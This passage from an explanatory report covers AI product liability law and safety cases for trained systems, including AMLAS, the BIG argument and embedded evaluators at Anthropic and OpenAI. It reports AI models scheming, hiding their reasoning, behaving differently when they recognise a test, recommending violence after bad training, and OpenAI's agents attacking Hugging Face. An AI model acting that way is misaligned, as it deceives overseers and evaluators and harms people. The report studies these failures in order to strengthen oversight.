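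These cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is also suing in strict liability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause that suit while related state cases proceed. The ruling didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

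### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil cases in general, not only product claims. If a maker sells the cart, a warehouse retrains it and a museum uses it, none of them can argue in defense that the network acted autonomously.

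Few defendants had tried this argument, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of it succeeding. The best-known attempt was in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

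Supporters wanted to settle the matter before companies spent years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that an AI system has no insurance or bank account, so if companies could blame it, injured people would get nothing and developers would have less reason to be careful. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute compared a company that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog.

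Industry groups opposed the bill as first drafted. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability for any harm linked to AI. Chamber of Progress said that it would discourage investment by restricting what defendants could argue before anyone had worked out when people should be able to sue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault.

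The final law expressly allows evidence on all three, and the Children's Advocacy Institute says that amendments in the Senate removed the opposition.

But the exception for foreseeability may still allow much of the banned argument. A company that can't argue that the network acted on its own can still argue that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen that training would make it act that way. In May 2025, before those amendments, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably.

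This makes little difference for the cart, because anyone could foresee a hand on the rail. For a new kind of failure, the permitted argument about foreseeability could decide the case, so the law doesn't guarantee that anybody will pay. In *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, Baker Botts expects the remaining defences to matter more and suggests that companies keep records of their testing, monitoring and model updates.

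### Proposals for national rules

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Its principles won't bind any court, but judges could adopt them, as many did with the Restatement's test for design defects.

Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals, such as doctors, use their tools, if the developers disclose how their models work and where they fail. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

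## What must a safety case argue when the design came from training?

Courts usually judge a design after it has injured somebody. In some industries, a company must also make a *safety case* beforehand. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### What a safety case contains

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after a fire at King's Cross station and a crash at Clapham. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and lets the company work out how to reach it, because detailed rules go out of date when technology changes quickly.

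*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that in nuclear power and rail, a regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. Self-driving car companies also use safety cases internally to decide whether to release a system and to manage its risks afterwards.

The cart with the one-line formula and the slow motor illustrates the parts of a safety case. Suppose a guard covers the rail up to the mark, and technicians work no closer than 10 centimetres beyond it. The *claim* is that the cart never reaches a technician's hand. The *argument* for this claim is that the cart approaches the mark without passing it at any gain up to about 0.38, and the software rejects gains above 0.3. The *evidence* includes the calculation, measurements of the motor, and a test in which the software rejected a gain of 0.4. The *assumptions* are what the engineers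 take as given, such as the cart starting from rest and the sensor reading correctly.

A case also needs an owner, the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop only when a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is stricter than the American risk-utility test. If a $40 bumper prevents $30 of harm, an American jury could reasonably excuse the maker for leaving it out, but a British owner would probably have to fit it.

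### Two cases for one cart

The case for the trained network is longer. Suppose its owner will accept one overrun of 10 centimetres in 100,000 trips, which at 200 trips a day means one about every 500 days. The top levels of the two cases could look like this:

| Part of the case | Tuned cart | Trained cart |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The cart never reaches a hand 10 centimetres beyond the mark | The same, except on at most one trip in 100,000 |
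| Operating conditions | Loads of up to 20 kilograms, a dry and level rail, a start from rest | The same |
| Model of the cart | The motor responds as the calculation assumes | The simulated cart moves like the real one |
| Controller | With every gain up to 0.3, the cart stays short of the mark | With this file of 65 weights, the cart stopped in time in every test run |
| Training data | No counterpart | The simulated trips covered all the operating conditions, including combinations of load and distance |
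| Fresh tests | No counterpart | Nobody used the test runs to train or choose the network |
| Monitoring against test results | No counterpart | The company logs where each trip ends, and withdraws the cart if overruns are more common than the tests suggested |
| Later changes | Technicians may choose any gain up to 0.3 | New weights need new tests and a revised case |

The three claims without a counterpart make up for the missing whole-range argument. An engineer with the formula doesn't have to show that anybody tried a 12-kilogram load from 25 centimetres away, because the calculation covers it, but an engineer with the network does have to show something like that. Agogino and colleagues ask for data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and somebody has to argue for each property.

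The claims also depend on one another. By the rule of three, the engineers need 300,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 100,000. At ten seconds a run, that would take 35 days of non-stop driving on a real rail, so they would do most of the runs in the simulator. If they do only 300 runs on the real rail, those runs support a failure rate below 1%, which is a thousand times the rate in the top claim, and the remaining evidence has to come from the simulator. The tuned case also relies on a model, but that model depends on only a few measurable properties of the motor, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.38 leaves some room for error.

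Monitoring can replace some of that trust in the simulator. A fleet of 100 carts, each making 200 trips a day, completes 300,000 trips in 15 days. The company could run the carts behind a fence for that long before it lets anyone work beside them. Those trips would give it real evidence for the rate it claimed, provided the carts carry similar loads afterwards.

### AMLAS and the BIG argument

Engineers at the University of York published a general method for building such cases in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the larger system. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a standard piece of argument with their own evidence. If verification fails, they may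 have to return to the data or even to the requirements.

In the second stage, engineers translate a requirement about the world into one about the network's output. For example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. For the network, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The full process produces 34 items of evidence.

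However, AMLAS covers only the trained component. Its top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements its engineers received, and the engineers state their assumption that those requirements are right. If the requirement were that the cart stop within a centimetre of the mark, a team could complete all six stages without considering the beakers. AMLAS also focuses on learning from examples with known answers, though Hawkins and colleagues suggest that parts of it may help with systems trained by trial and error.

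York's newer method, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), makes AMLAS one module of a safety case for the whole system. Engineers have to argue that the system is safe both within and outside its intended conditions, so the cart's case would have to cover a 30-kilogram load and a wet rail. They also attach a separate argument to the list of hazards, explaining how they found and reviewed each hazard. At the top of the case is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk, which for the cart would address the warehouse's gain in speed and the risk to the technicians' fingers.

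This gives somebody the job of looking for missing hazards but can't guarantee that they will find them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

### Arguing that a model cannot cause the harm

BIG has a separate module for general-purpose AI models, whose safety is harder to argue for than a cart's. A chatbot may have millions of users who can ask it for anything, so nobody can list its operating conditions in much detail. Most published work on safety cases for the most advanced models starts instead from a few catastrophes that a model might cause or help someone cause.

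The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument has three steps:

1. Experts identify the ways in which a model could contribute to such an event.
2. For each of these, they set a red line, a level of ability below which the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.
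3. Tests show that the model is below every red line.

People often get more out of a model after its release by writing better prompts or training it further. The sketch therefore includes a margin for about a year of such improvements, and the company has to write a new case once the margin is used up.

No test could confirm the figure of one in ten million directly, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million years without a catastrophe. The figure rests on the experts' judgement about where to put the red lines. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it would be good enough for a real model.

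Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm has an advantage when its design came from training, because the argument doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave. For example, training on insecure code made models recommend violence but gave them no new knowledge of how to carry it out. Such a change would undermine a safety case based on good behaviour, but not necessarily one based on inability.

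The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that one version of the template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument to connect them. The equivalent for the cart would be attaching 300 test reports to the claim "the cart is safe" without explaining why the test runs resemble the trips it will make.

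Arguments from inability also stop working as models improve. After what it found in its Astra model, for example, OpenAI can hardly argue that the model is unable to hack. The same may be happening with AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

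### Arguing from how a model behaves

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue that it won't cause any. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer could combine, and rates each on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument gets full marks on all three criteria. Monitoring, externalised reasoning and testbeds rank highest. Monitoring is one of several arguments that rely on restraints outside the model, which can work even if the model itself is untrustworthy.

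*Externalised reasoning* means that the model works through hard problems in writing, so people can check what it writes for harmful plans. A safety case based on this depends on the writing reflecting what the model actually does, and a training error such as Google's accidental penalty can undermine that. A careful case would therefore need to argue that nothing in training rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning.

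A *testbed* is a setting in which developers check whether their methods work, for example by deliberately training a fault into a model and seeing whether their tests detect it. If the tests find nine out of ten planted faults, a clean result on a new model is much stronger evidence than it would otherwise be. But faults that arise on their own may look different from planted ones, so the tests could still miss them.

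Developers can also measure bad behaviour and try to train it away. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. That work cut the rate of *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 cases in a million tasks, if the rate in use matched the rate in tests.

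A model's behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in use, because it may act differently when it recognises a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave. The cart's network can't recognise a test, since it receives only two numbers and gives the same command for the same readings wherever it is. A language model receives pages of text, which may contain signs that the situation is artificial.

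This undermines more than one claim in a safety case. On the cart, engineers can support a lower failure rate by running more tests, but a model that recognises tests could pass any number of them and still misbehave in use, because the tests no longer represent normal operation. Developers can make tests more realistic, examine records of real use, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, though interpretability tools can also miss things.

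### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger of fire.

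A developer of AI models could easily make the same mistake. Its staff may have used a model for months before anyone writes the case, and the company wants to release it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

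Feakins and colleagues blame the way AI researchers have used safety cases rather than the method itself. They argue that most safety-case work on frontier models tries to justify a release after the model is finished. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not simply because they passed tests. They want the case to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model. Habli also helped to develop the BIG argument, so this recommendation favours a method from his own group, but the criticism applies especially well to trained designs. Once a model is finished, nobody can inspect the reasons for its weights, and people have already made the choices they can explain (the data, the objective, the penalties).

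One common remedy is to list *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one before relying on the claim. For the claim that the cart's tests were fresh, a defeater might be "the first network failed, and we retrained it until one passed". The engineers can answer this with new test runs. For the claim that the simulator is accurate, a defeater might be "nobody has compared it with a worn rail", which they could answer only by measuring a worn rail.

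Defeaters help with doubts that occur to the people writing the safety case, so someone else also needs to look for problems they missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Who owns the case and who checks it?

Buhl and colleagues suggest that one team in the company write the safety case, a second review it, and senior managers decide whether to release the system and take responsibility for the risk. But all of them work for a company that profits from the release, so they have much the same incentives.

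Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases and argue that the risk from particular models is low, and METR has reviewed them. For the pilot report in 2025, METR received the unredacted text, interviewed key employees, and saw a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

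The reviews have had some effect. METR (2026) also examined a February report arguing that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, which is all an outside reader would have had, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Reviewing a finished document still leaves out much of what happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits if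 companies agree, but its reasoning matches what Feakins and colleagues say about other industries.

Both companies began admitting evaluators in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and says they shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

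Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers get the claim and an outline of the argument and have to trust METR about the rest, which is better than having to trust the developer.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. It will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded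 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce is therefore checking the quality of evidence that a safety case would use, rather than the model itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

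OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The restriction on conversations matters most for finding defeaters. An assessor can use documents to work through a list of known risks, but an employee may know about a problem that nobody has written down.

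A company that builds a product from one of these models is responsible for the product's safety case, but most of the evidence about the model belongs to its developer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model that they could build on. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, add that the way developers make these models can be more complex than established methods were designed to handle. A hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients, for example, can test it on its own patients' questions, but it can't make claims about training data it has never seen.

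### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case from companies that sign it. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, they must explain in writing why its risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amounts to a list of defeaters. They also agree to assign responsibility for these risks to particular managers, and to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

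American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law with such a requirement.

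How much these audits achieve will depend on what the auditors examine. A safety framework is a policy for all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one model in one setting. Buhl and colleagues point out that following a framework doesn't show that a model is safe unless somebody also justifies the framework's thresholds. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could approve one that set its thresholds too high.
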